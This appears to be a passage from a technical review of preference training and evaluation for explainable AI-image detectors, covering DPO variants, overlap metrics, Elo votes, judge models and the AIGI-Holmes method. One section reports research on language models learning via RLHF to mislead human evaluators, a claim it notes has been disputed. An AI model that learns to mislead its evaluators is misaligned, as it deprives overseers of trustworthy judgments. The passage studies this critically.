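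*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can move probability to outputs outside the pair, particularly ones that were already probable. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) observed this in Pythia-410M, where both answers in the pairs became less probable while probability concentrated on outputs that were already likely. In a detector that has just finished SFT, those outputs may well be the stock reasons that the corrections were meant to replace.

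DPO-Positive can still rank the best answer last when some pairs of answers are compared much more often than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy case with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The data contained 50 comparisons between the answers worth 1 and 0, but only 5 for each of the other pairings. DPO gave the best answer the lowest probability, 0.21, and DPO-Positive also ranked it last. With 10 comparisons per pairing, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 0.48. Corrections that mostly concern hands could similarly distort what a detector learns about lettering.

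### Giving the corrected words more weight

Yu and colleagues tried to direct training towards the edit itself. Their dense DPO replaces the log-probability of each answer with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi_{\text{dense}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \in \text{unchanged}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in \text{corrected}} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected tokens, and Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5. In an answer with 60 unchanged and 8 corrected tokens, this raises the corrected tokens' share of the total weight from 12% to 40%. But tokens before the first edit cancel in plain DPO. If 40 of the 60 unchanged tokens come before that edit, the corrected tokens already make up 29% of the remaining 28, and dense DPO raises their share to 67%.

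Dividing by $N$ may matter as much as the weighting. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the 8 corrected tokens by 4 in total and changes nothing else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used for RLHF-V, the plain DPO loss falls to 0.127 and training on this pair almost stops. The dense loss is still 0.644, so training on the pair continues to change the model. Dividing by $N$ also means that the two answers' shared opening no longer cancels if their values of $N$ differ.

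The measured benefit is too small to show that the weighting works. The shares of answers with a false statement, 55.5% and 57.5%, differ by three answers out of 146. Dense DPO made errors about positions in six fewer answers than plain DPO, but it made errors about numbers in four more.

Studies of text-only models give stronger evidence for concentrating on the edit. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covers instructions about how a model should reason, such as which language to reason in. An editor found the first place where Qwen3-32B broke the instruction and replaced fewer than two tokens on average. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the editor corrected it again if necessary.

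| Training | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| SFT on the whole edited text | 40.3% |
| SFT loss on the edited tokens only | 87% |

Both trained versions used the same texts, so the gain comes from where the loss was applied and from a penalty that kept the rest of the model's output close to the original. But a model that can already reason in Chinese only has to learn when to do it, whereas a detector may be unable to recognise what the correction describes. Yakovleva and colleagues also used the SFT loss and did not test a DPO version.

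Weighting tokens within a pair does not help if other pairs dominate training. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO quickly fits pairs whose answers are easy to tell apart but lags on pairs with subtle differences. In a mixed set of corrections, complete rewrites could therefore have more influence than changes to a single word. Qiu and colleagues estimated how easy each pair was and limited the influence of the easy ones. This reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions with hallucinations from 35.7% under plain DPO to 28.0%.

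### Corrections the model would not have written

*DCRM* (2025) proposes a score for preference pairs that favours large differences in the wanted features and small differences in everything else. This supports small edits, but a large gap between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model also lowers the score. A correction can change very few words and still produce text the model would hardly ever write. Researchers call such text "off-policy" and text the model might well produce "on-policy".

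Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO cannot learn strictly off-policy text. The best policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. But language models do not normally assign a probability of exactly zero, so in principle they can learn any correction. In practice, training on a pair can almost stop long before the model starts writing the corrected text.

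For example, suppose a correction contains eight words to which the model gives a probability of 0.0001 each. Training raises each probability twentyfold, to 0.002, and changes nothing else. The margin $m$ is now $8 \times \log 20 \approx 24$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.087, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ drops from 0.5 to 0.08. The pair now has little effect on training, but the model would still almost never write those eight words.

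Yang and colleagues observed much the same in practice. Across 200 answers that GPT-4V had substantially revised, plain DPO hardly changed the average log-probability of the revised versions. Their remedy, OPA-DPO, first fine-tunes the model on the corrections, then uses that fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference model for preference training.

They applied this to LLaVA-1.5, using 4,800 examples in which GPT-4V minimally corrected the model's own answers. The fine-tuning stage also used a separate reference answer for each example. They tested the models on AMBER, a set of 1,004 pictures, each with a list of the objects in it. Coverage is the share of listed objects that a model mentions.

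| Training | 7B: hallucination rate | 7B: coverage | 13B: hallucination rate | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference training | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| Both, in that order | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Combining fine-tuning with preference training roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with either stage alone. Fine-tuning did as well as preference training in the smaller model and better in the larger one, so it is at least worth trying for developers who collect corrections. Some of the benefit may come from the additional reference answers, and GPT-4V made all the corrections, so the results do not show how well human corrections would work.

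*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids off-policy text by having the model write both answers. The model writes the chosen answer from the picture and an enlarged crop of the area it attends to most, and the rejected answer from the picture with that area partly erased. A further set of pairs contrasts answers to clean and noisy pictures. The researchers took their pictures and questions from RLHF-V but used its human corrections only to train models for comparison.

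| AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.4% | 29.0% |
| DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections | 34.5% | 29.3% |
| P2-DPO | 26.7% | 24.9% |

The human corrections had almost no effect here, but they were corrections of Muffin's answers. A fairer test would have used corrections of each model's own answers. The 26.7% figure is also uncertain, because the paper's comparison of P2-DPO's components gives 29.3% for what appears to be the same model.

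Zhang and colleagues' method suits errors that the model can fix by looking more closely. If a sixth finger is visible in the enlarged crop, the model may write a better explanation without human help. But if the model still misses the finger, both answers will omit it, and only outside feedback can add it.

### What deletions teach

When a reviewer deletes a false claim $d$ from between an opening $p$ and an ending $s$, the two texts differ as follows:

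$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = -\log \pi_\theta(d \mid x, p) + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, p)}{\pi_\theta(s \mid x, p, d)}$$

Training makes the whole deleted sentence less probable. If the sentence is "The man's left hand has six fingers", the loss falls equally whether the model becomes less likely to write "six" or less likely to mention the hand. If the reviewer had instead replaced the sentence with "The man's left hand has no thumbnail", the words up to "has" would have cancelled in the loss, and training would not have directly made the model less likely to mention hands.

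A model can easily lower its hallucination rate by making fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, 40% of descriptions with ten claims contain an error. With five claims, the figure falls to 23%, although the model's perception has not improved.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, found this in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with methods that give a whole description a single reward. The descriptions became more accurate, but in the test of detailed descriptions the average number of facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO.

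Preference training has less consistent effects. Long and colleagues evaluated models on AMBER with a single score that combines accuracy and coverage. Plain DPO raised the score slightly, from 76.5 to 77.7, while OPA-DPO lowered it to 67.8. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision and LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on the same preference pairs. Coverage fell from 74.8% to 66.5% in the first model but rose from 51.0% to 58.4% in the second. So the DPO loss doesn't always make models say less. The effect depends heavily on the model, and probably also on whether the chosen answers contain fewer claims than the rejected ones.

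RLHF-V's human corrections seem to have had this effect on LLaVA-1.5-13B. In figures that Yang and colleagues compiled, the hallucination rate fell from 31.8% to 25.1%, and coverage fell from 51.9% to 46.1%.

Long and colleagues' solution is to reward each part of a sentence separately. A part gets a positive reward for naming objects that are in the picture, a negative reward for naming invented objects, and a slightly negative reward for naming no objects. This raised their combined score to 82.8. Developers who use corrections could try something similar by asking reviewers to replace false claims with true ones where possible.

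### What the loss conveys about the image

Both texts in a correction pair are about the same picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that such pairs do little to train the parts of a model that process images, because two similar texts depend on the picture in similar ways and their gradients largely cancel. But the cancellation mostly affects the words the texts share. The remaining gradient comes largely from the words that differ, such as "bus" and "awning", which ought to depend on the picture.

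A bigger problem is that the model can reduce the loss without using the picture, by making "bus" more probable than "awning" in every explanation. To see when training would link the words to the picture instead, let the change in the log-odds of mentioning extra fingers be $c + wv$. Here $v$ is 1 if the hand has extra fingers and −1 if it is normal, $c$ is the part of the change that does not depend on the picture, and $w$ is the influence of the picture. Both $c$ and $w$ start at 0. Training on a correction that deletes the mention for a normal hand lowers $c$ and raises $w$, each by a small amount $k$. Training on a correction that adds the mention for a hand with extra fingers raises both by $k$.

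| Corrections | Change for a normal hand | Change for extra fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Two deletions | $-4k$ | 0 |
| One deletion and one addition | $-2k$ | $+2k$ |

Training on a mixture of deletions and additions makes the model rely more on the picture, because the changes to the habit cancel and the changes to $w$ add up. Deletions alone also don't harm true claims here, but only because the habit and the influence of the picture change equally fast. If the habit is easier to change, the model will also mention real extra fingers less often.

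Some evidence suggests that habits account for much of the effect. *mDPO* reports about the same hallucination score when the pictures are removed from preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about text in photographs, in cases where its attention was already strongly focused on the right area. Training on RLHF-V's corrections focused attention slightly more but left accuracy almost unchanged (65.7%, compared with 66.3% before). P2-DPO raised accuracy to 70.1%.

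Developers can add pairs in which the text stays the same and the picture changes, so that the model cannot satisfy them with a habit that ignores the picture. Yang and colleagues did this in OPA-DPO, training the model to assign a higher probability to a correct answer when given the original picture than when given a copy with 30% of its pixels masked. Removing this part of the loss raised the 7B model's hallucination rate from 11.6% to 15.4%, and the share of its descriptions that got stuck in repetition from 0.6% to 15.7%.

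But the pair does not show which part of the picture should matter. If all the garbled lettering in the training pictures is on red buses, a detector that responds to the colour red can reach the same loss as one that reads the letters.

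## How explanations are scored, and what the scores miss

Developers who train a detector on corrections can check whether its explanations have improved by comparing them with reference texts, asking people to vote, or having a judge model rate them. They can also alter the picture and see how the output changes.

| Measure | What it compares | Gaps it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The explanation with a reference text | Wording |
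| Human votes | Two explanations of the same picture | Wording, and signs of a perception gap if voters check the claims |
| Judge models | One or two explanations with the picture | The same, as far as the judge can see the flaws itself |
| Intervention tests | The output before and after a change to the picture | Perception, hidden-signal and faithfulness |

### Shared words

BLEU, a score originally designed for machine translation, counts how many of an explanation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference text. Let $p_n$ be the share of its $n$-word sequences that do, and $N$ the longest length counted. Then

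$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

$B$ penalises explanations shorter than the reference text and equals 1 for all others. Suppose the reference text is "The man's left hand has six fingers", and his right hand is normal.

| Explanation | True? | Single words shared | Word pairs shared | BLEU ($N=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man's right hand has six fingers." | No | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.76 |
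| "One finger too many is visible on his left hand." | Yes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.15 |

ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, gives more weight to how much of the reference text reappears in the explanation. The false explanation contains 86% of the reference text's individual words, and the true one contains 29%. METEOR also accepts synonyms and other forms of a word, so it would match "finger" with "fingers". CIDEr, which comes from image captioning, gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset, so stock phrases add less to the score. These refinements don't help here, because the false explanation still shares far more words with the reference text.

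BERTScore compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words, which lets it recognise paraphrases, but it doesn't use the picture either. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) scored explanations from 16 models with all of these measures except CIDEr. Gemma 3 12B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B both had a BERTScore of 0.60, and their single-word BLEU scores were 0.05 and 0.04. A judge model given the pictures rated their explanations 2.70 and 3.59 out of 5.

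Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *XPlainVerse*, tried to compare content instead of wording. They had a language model list the objects and the pieces of evidence in each explanation, then check which of them also appeared in the reference text, and the other way round. This gives an EntityScore for the objects and an EvidenceScore for the evidence, both between 0 and 1. The researchers fine-tuned several models on manipulated photographs and tested them on pictures from familiar and unfamiliar image generators. These are the results for LLaVA-1.6-7B:

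| Measure | Familiar generators | Unfamiliar generators |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (F1-score) | 96.2% | 25.1% |
| BERTScore | 0.703 | 0.642 |
| EntityScore | 0.453 | 0.333 |
| EvidenceScore | 0.361 | 0.200 |

Detection collapsed and EvidenceScore fell by 45%, but BERTScore fell by only 9%. A developer who looked only at BERTScore would hardly have noticed that the explanations no longer cited the right evidence.

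A good explanation can still get a low EvidenceScore, because a picture may have several flaws and an explanation gets no credit for naming a real flaw that is missing from the reference text. When five people independently explained the same ten images, agreement between their explanations was only 0.5 for objects and 0.44 for evidence.

Correction training makes overlap scores harder to interpret. If the corrections and the reference texts come from the same people or the same language model, a detector can raise its score just by learning their style.

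### Votes and Elo ratings

Votes do not require a reference text. People see two explanations of the same picture and choose the better one, and researchers often turn the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two detectors, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 75 points gives a win probability of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.1875}) = 0.606$, or about 61%. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the hidden score rescaled so that each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10.

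After each comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the step size. If $K$ is 32, a detector with a 75-point lead gains 12.6 points by winning and drops 19.4 by losing. Small leads need many votes to be convincing. If one detector wins 61% of its comparisons with another, it takes about 85 comparisons for the result to differ from chance at the usual 5% level.

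*Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* shows how far votes can diverge from accuracy. Seven general-purpose models judged 500 photographs and 500 AI-generated images and explained their verdicts, and people then compared the explanations in pairs. These were the four highest-rated models:

| Model | Correct verdicts | Elo rating | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 1836 | 94.3% |
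| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 1702 | 89.6% |
| o3 | 88.9% | 1262 | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 941 | 33.1% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven detectors but came fourth in the votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, although it recognised only 58.2% of the AI-generated images. This mismatch is partly deliberate, because voters were instructed to look for invented details, missed flaws and irrelevant points, but to judge an argument's logic whether or not its conclusion was right. The ratings are therefore little help in deciding whether to trust a detector's verdicts.

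People also wrote 100 explanations for a second round of voting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations beat the human ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's beat them in 31 of 38. The paper suggests voters liked the models' longer and more detailed explanations, despite instructions not to reward length. If so, a detector that learns from short human corrections could lose votes while becoming more accurate.

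The second round also shows that Elo ratings from few votes are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 234 points ahead of the human writers, which implies a 79% win rate, but it had won 94% of the time. Every rating started at 1200, and 36 comparisons were probably too few for the ratings to settle.

### How well judge models match people

Collecting votes is slow, so developers often use a multimodal model as the judge. The same benchmark tested the seven models as judges on about 3,000 pairs of explanations. For each pair, the judge could prefer either explanation, call a tie, or reject both.

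| | Agreement with people, all four options | Agreement when there was a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 82.3% |
| A second person | 68.0% | 98.3% |

The paper emphasises the ten-point gap between the best judge and people when there was a clear winner. But with all four options, the best judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The human figures come from two annotators and 100 pairs, so they are less precise than the others. Newer models have replaced all seven judges.

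Even a judge that matched these votes exactly would be only as good as the voters, and it would also rank GPT-4o fourth.

Kuckreja and colleagues tried to base their judge, DeepfakeJudge, on evidence instead of overall preference. Six annotators, who knew which images were fake, drew boxes around visible flaws and described them. GPT-4o-mini turned these notes into explanations that served as the best examples. A language model then wrote versions at four lower levels of quality, and a second model checked that each version matched its intended level. The researchers used the results to train two small models to rate explanations and to choose the better of two.

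The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, chose the intended explanation in 96.2% of the generated pairs and agreed with people on 98.9% of the pairs they had labelled. Qwen3-VL-235B, which was not trained for this task, scored 93.2% on the generated pairs and 99.4% on the human-labelled ones. The training therefore mainly allowed a much smaller model to judge the pairs about as accurately.

These figures probably overstate how well DeepfakeJudge would do in practice. The human test started with 100 pairs and kept only those on which two annotators agreed. Many of the bad explanations were made bad on purpose, and a detector's real mistakes may be harder to spot. The judge also receives the correct verdict along with the picture, so it can mark down an explanation just for supporting the wrong verdict, without examining the evidence. This may be one reason it tended to give higher ratings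 to models that detected fakes well.

Kuckreja and colleagues also asked ten people to choose between explanations from four sources, with faithfulness as one of the criteria. They chose the explanations based on human annotations for 70% of the images. But these texts did not explain any detector's verdict, so they could not be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The participants were judging whether the texts matched the images.

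### Judges that accept what sounds plausible

A judge model may also accept a claim because the text supports it, without checking the picture. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 judge models and 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. Each question came with an answer; 84 of the answers were right and 96 were wrong. The judges assessed each answer on its own, and then with an explanation that supported it.

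On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation but only 29.7% of those with a plain one. Deliberately persuasive arguments, which used techniques such as threats and compliments, had about the same effect. The share of right answers that the judges rejected also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%.

Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general readiness to accept them. Let $C$ be the share of wrong answers rejected, $I$ the share of right answers rejected, and $z$ the function that converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Then

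$$d' = z(C) - z(I), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(C) + z(I)]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means the judge accepts answers more readily. Putting the average rates into these formulas gives a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain ones, while $c$ falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly changing their ability to discriminate. Overall accuracy barely reflects this. It fell by less than 2 percentage points, because the gain from accepting more right answers offset most of the loss from accepting more wrong ones.

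The content of the explanation mattered, since generic text that did not support the answer made judges slightly stricter. In a separate test on everyday scenes, the judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% with an explanation and a red box around the object named in the answer. Some detectors mark suspicious areas in a similar way, so their marks might also make a false reason look better supported.

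To see how much the judges relied on the picture, Cai and colleagues repeated the main test with 11 judges and replaced every picture with a blank one.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, no explanation | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| Picture and plain explanation | 25.7% | 12.8% |
| Blank image, no explanation | 59.9% | 54.3% |
| Blank image and plain explanation | 37.1% | 29.6% |

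Without the picture, the judges rejected right and wrong answers at similar rates, so the picture helped them tell the two apart. With a blank image and an explanation, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They had no option to say they could not tell, though they could have rejected every answer.

Plain explanations did not mislead every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. The proprietary models ran at their lowest level of reasoning, so more reasoning might help them, but six open models still rated wrong answers higher with an explanation even when they reasoned first. In a test of persuasive arguments with ten judges, telling the judges to be conservative raised the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 24.4% to 30.4%, still well below the 40.2% without any explanation.

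The study did not include AI-image detection, and the judges assessed answers, not the quality of explanations. Its findings are still a good reason to distrust a rise in judge scores after correction training, because the new explanations may be more plausible without being more accurate. Developers can check a judge by giving it explanations that contain known false claims, and by repeating the test with blank images.

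### Can people be misled too?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar weakness in people. The researchers used RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct. When the training used a reward model built for this task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before training to 65.1% after it, although the model's accuracy hardly improved. In another test, students checked computer programs, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

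These results are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim.

One failed replication does not show that people are safe from this effect, and the incentive also exists in correction training. If a reviewer believes a false claim, it stays in the chosen answer, and training on that pair does not discourage it. Claims that reviewers easily recognise as false disappear first, so the false claims that remain may be harder to spot.

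Narang and colleagues' raters preferred model-written explanations in 61.8% of comparisons and human-written ones in 30.0%. These votes do not settle whether the model-written explanations were better or whether their fluency and detail impressed the raters. The model-written explanations may have been better because the models had received the original photograph, the instruction for editing it and a list of the changes. The raters also scored these explanations higher for grounding in the picture.

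A direct test of whether correction training makes false claims more convincing would use explanations in which the truth of every claim is known. Suppose reviewers overlook 10% of the false claims in a detector's explanations before training and 25% afterwards. The remaining false claims would then be more convincing, even if there were fewer of them. Researchers would need to report both the number of false claims and the share that reviewers overlook, because the share of approved explanations could rise if false claims became either rarer or more convincing.

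### Changing the evidence

To find out whether a detector used the evidence given in its explanation, researchers have to change that evidence. For example, they could retouch the waving man's left hand to have five fingers instead of six, then run the detector again.

| Verdict after retouching | Explanation after retouching | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident or "real" | No longer mentions six fingers | The extra finger influenced both, which supports faithfulness |
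| Unchanged | No longer mentions six fingers | The model detects the finger, but other evidence is enough for the verdict |
| Less confident or "real" | Still mentions six fingers | The claim does not depend on the finger, but the retouching changed something else that the verdict uses |
| Unchanged | Still mentions six fingers | The claim is a stock reason or a guess |

Explanations can vary by chance, so researchers should generate several for each version of the picture. If 18 of 20 explanations mention six fingers before the hand is retouched, and 3 of 20 do afterwards, the claim clearly depends on the hand.

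The test also needs a control, because any retouching could affect the verdict. Researchers can make a similar change to a part of the picture that the explanation does not mention. Let $s$ be the log-odds of the verdict "fake", $x_{\text{cited}}$ the picture with the cited evidence changed, and $x_{\text{control}}$ the picture with the other part changed. The effect of the cited evidence is then

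$$D = s(x_{\text{control}}) - s(x_{\text{cited}})$$

If the probability of "fake" is 0.97 after the control change and 0.95 after the change to the hand, $D$ is $3.48 - 2.94 = 0.54$. Log-odds are useful because many detectors give probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a large change in the evidence may barely affect the probability.

Hopf and colleagues' test with covered faces had such a control. Retouching only the extra finger is more precise than covering the whole area, but an image generator may leave new pixel traces, and the detector may still answer "fake" because of them. Manual retouching can leave traces too. Covering the area with a grey patch needs no generator, but it produces a picture unlike anything in the training data.

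A negative result is also easy to misread. If the picture contains both garbled lettering and a sixth finger, removing either flaw may leave the verdict unchanged because the other is enough, even though the model could have used both. Researchers can check this by removing the flaws separately and then together. If removing every flaw the explanation mentions doesn't change the verdict, the explanation probably omits something important.

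Researchers can also test for hidden signals by changing only the pixel traces. Lin and colleagues' reconstructed photographs would suit this test. Suppose a detector calls an original photograph real but calls its reconstruction fake, saying that the hand looks deformed. If the hand looks the same in both pictures, the stated reason is very unlikely to account for the change in verdict. Researchers would need to check that the reconstruction didn't alter the hand, because image generators often blur small details such as fingers and lettering.

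## AIGI-Holmes: corrections applied to a detector's explanations

Zhou and colleagues evaluated AIGI-Holmes with word overlap, judge models and human votes, but they ran no intervention tests, so their results cannot show whether the explanations are faithful. It is also hard to isolate how the corrections changed the text, because they were a small part of a long training process.

### Training in three stages

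AIGI-Holmes learns to tell real images from fake ones before it learns to explain the difference. Its two visual components are CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and a small network that processes differences between neighbouring pixels, as in Tan and colleagues' detector. In the first training stage, Zhou and colleagues gave each component its own classifier and trained both on images labelled "real" or "fake".

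They then connected the two components to the language model, fine-tuned it on 65,000 images with written explanations, and finally applied DPO. The visual components stayed frozen during SFT and DPO.

The researchers used LoRA for CLIP and the language model, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices.

| | Visual pre-training | SFT | DPO |
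|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that change | CLIP, pixel network and their classifiers | Language model and projector | Language model and projector |
| LoRA rank | 4 | 128 | 48 |
| Passes through the data | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Batch size | 32 | 16 | 4, accumulated over 2 steps |
| Learning rate | Not given | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $\beta$ | – | – | 0.1 |

### Pairs that contrast verdicts

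Most of the preference pairs contain no corrections. For at least 45,000 images, Zhou and colleagues paired two explanations by their annotator models. The chosen explanation supports the right verdict, and the rejected one supports the wrong verdict.

One such pair is about a picture of electric cars at a charging station. The chosen text gives ten reasons why the picture is fake, including shadows that fall in different directions, overly smooth edges and charging cables that seem too flexible. The rejected text calls the picture real because the shadows match a single light source and the edges look natural. Both texts cover the aspects listed in the annotation prompt, and at most one can be right about the shadows. Training on this pair favours the right verdict but also the kind of stock reasons the corrections were supposed to remove.

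The verdict does not cancel in these pairs. Let $p$ be the shared opening "This is a", $v_w$ and $v_l$ the right and wrong verdicts, and $e_w$ and $e_l$ the text that follows each of them. Then

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, p)}{\pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, p)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid x, p, v_w)}{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid x, p, v_l)}$$

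The verdict's part of this expression is the log-odds of the right answer, so DPO on these pairs trains the model to classify as well as to explain. If "fake" is the right answer and its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9, with "real" having the remaining probability, the margin grows by 0.81.

### From a draft to a correction pair

The remaining 4,000 pairs are corrections. For half, three of the paper's authors and two annotators whom the authors had trained read the SFT model's explanations and suggested changes. For the other half, multimodal models suggested changes to explanations of pictures with a known defect. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then rewrote the explanations according to the suggestions.

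Zhou and colleagues show each step for a picture of an older man and woman doing yoga in a park:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| SFT model's explanation | The person on the left has an extra finger on the right hand. The person on the right has an extra finger on the left hand, and distorted, overlong fingers. |
| Reviewer's note | "Abnormal number of fingers, excessively long finger ratio, and one extra leg" |
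| DeepSeek-V3's version | The man has an extra thumb and distorted, overlong fingers bent at unnatural angles. The woman has an irregularly shaped hand with too many fingers, which are overlong and awkwardly placed. The woman also seems to have an extra leg. |

The SFT model's explanation became the rejected answer, and DeepSeek-V3's version became the chosen one. The extra leg is a good example of what a correction can add, since it is specific, easy to check and missing from the original explanation.

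The other changes are harder to justify. DeepSeek-V3 received the explanation and the note but not the picture, and was instructed not to add information. Yet the extra thumb, the unnatural angles and the irregular shape appear in neither text, and the note doesn't say whose leg it is. The new version also omits which hands have extra fingers, although the reviewer had not objected to that detail. The added details may be true, but no person supplied them, and Zhou and colleagues do not report checking them against the picture. DPO treats all these differences as improvements.

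Another correction pair is about a teddy bear with a metal block on its head. The original explanation gives five reasons, including a stock remark that the fur is too uniform. The corrected version keeps all five with small cuts and adds three about balance, weight and materials. One cut removes a detail that readers could have checked, that the bear shows no visible deformation under the block. A new reason instead makes the general claim that a soft toy could not carry such a weight without deforming.

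The rewriting prompt requires the first sentence, "This is a fake image", to stay the same. The verdict therefore cancels in these pairs.

### Inconsistencies in the published method

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to choose between conflicting descriptions of it:

| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for the verdict-contrast pairs | 45,000, in the method section | 65,000, in the introduction |
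| Prompts for these pairs | One for each verdict, in the text | The same prompt twice, in the pseudocode |
| Stored correction pairs | Original and corrected explanation, in the text | Corrected explanation only, in the pseudocode |
| Reference model for DPO | The description of the stages suggests the SFT model | The notes to the loss name a model that has already had a first round of preference training |
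| Accuracy on recent generators before DPO, with visual pre-training | 97.2%, in the main paper | 98.2%, in the supplement |

The pseudocode errors are probably slips, because the printed example pairs match the text. The reference model is a bigger problem, because Zhou and colleagues describe no first round of preference training, and readers cannot tell whether there was one or what data it used. They also don't explain the "domain label generator" that they mention training during SFT.

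The text also overstates AIGI-Holmes's lead over the best earlier method on images from the generator VAR. It gives the lead as 6.0 percentage points, but the results table shows 0.8 points, with AIGI-Holmes at 99.6% and a detector called LaRE at 98.8%.

### Scores before and after preference training

Zhou and colleagues compared explanations of 1,000 test images with reference texts and had their four annotator models rate the explanations from 1 to 5. People voted on explanations of 100 images.

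| Measure | GPT-4o | AIGI-Holmes before DPO | AIGI-Holmes after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.622 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.375 |
| METEOR | 0.306 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| CIDEr | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Judge: Qwen2VL-72B | 4.102 | 4.119 | 4.196 |
| Judge: InternVL2-76B | 4.010 | 3.918 | 4.011 |
| Judge: InternVL2.5-78B | 4.032 | 4.150 | 4.189 |
| Judge: Pixtral-124B | 4.010 | 4.130 | 4.227 |
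| Human votes (Elo) | 10.271 | 10.670 | 11.420 |

Eight of the nine measures improved after DPO, and METEOR fell slightly. Among the word-overlap measures, BLEU-1, which counts single words, had the largest absolute gain. But the reference texts came from much the same process as the corrections. Annotators noted what was wrong with an explanation, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it. A detector that learned DeepSeek-V3's writing style would score higher even if its claims about the pictures were no more accurate.

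Length could also explain the pattern. Suppose the reference text has 100 words, and a 180-word explanation contains 80 of them. Its BLEU-1 score is 80/180, or 0.444. If training removes 52 non-matching words, the score rises to 80/128, or 0.625, although the explanation has gained no correct words. METEOR would hardly change, because it depends mostly on how much of the reference text reappears. Cutting these words could be a real improvement if they were stock reasons, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the length of the explanations.

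CIDEr, the most favourable of the overlap scores, more than quadrupled to 0.107, though this is still very low. Because CIDEr discounts common phrases, a general DeepSeek-V3 style would not raise it much, so the increase suggests that the explanations now share more distinctive wording with the references.

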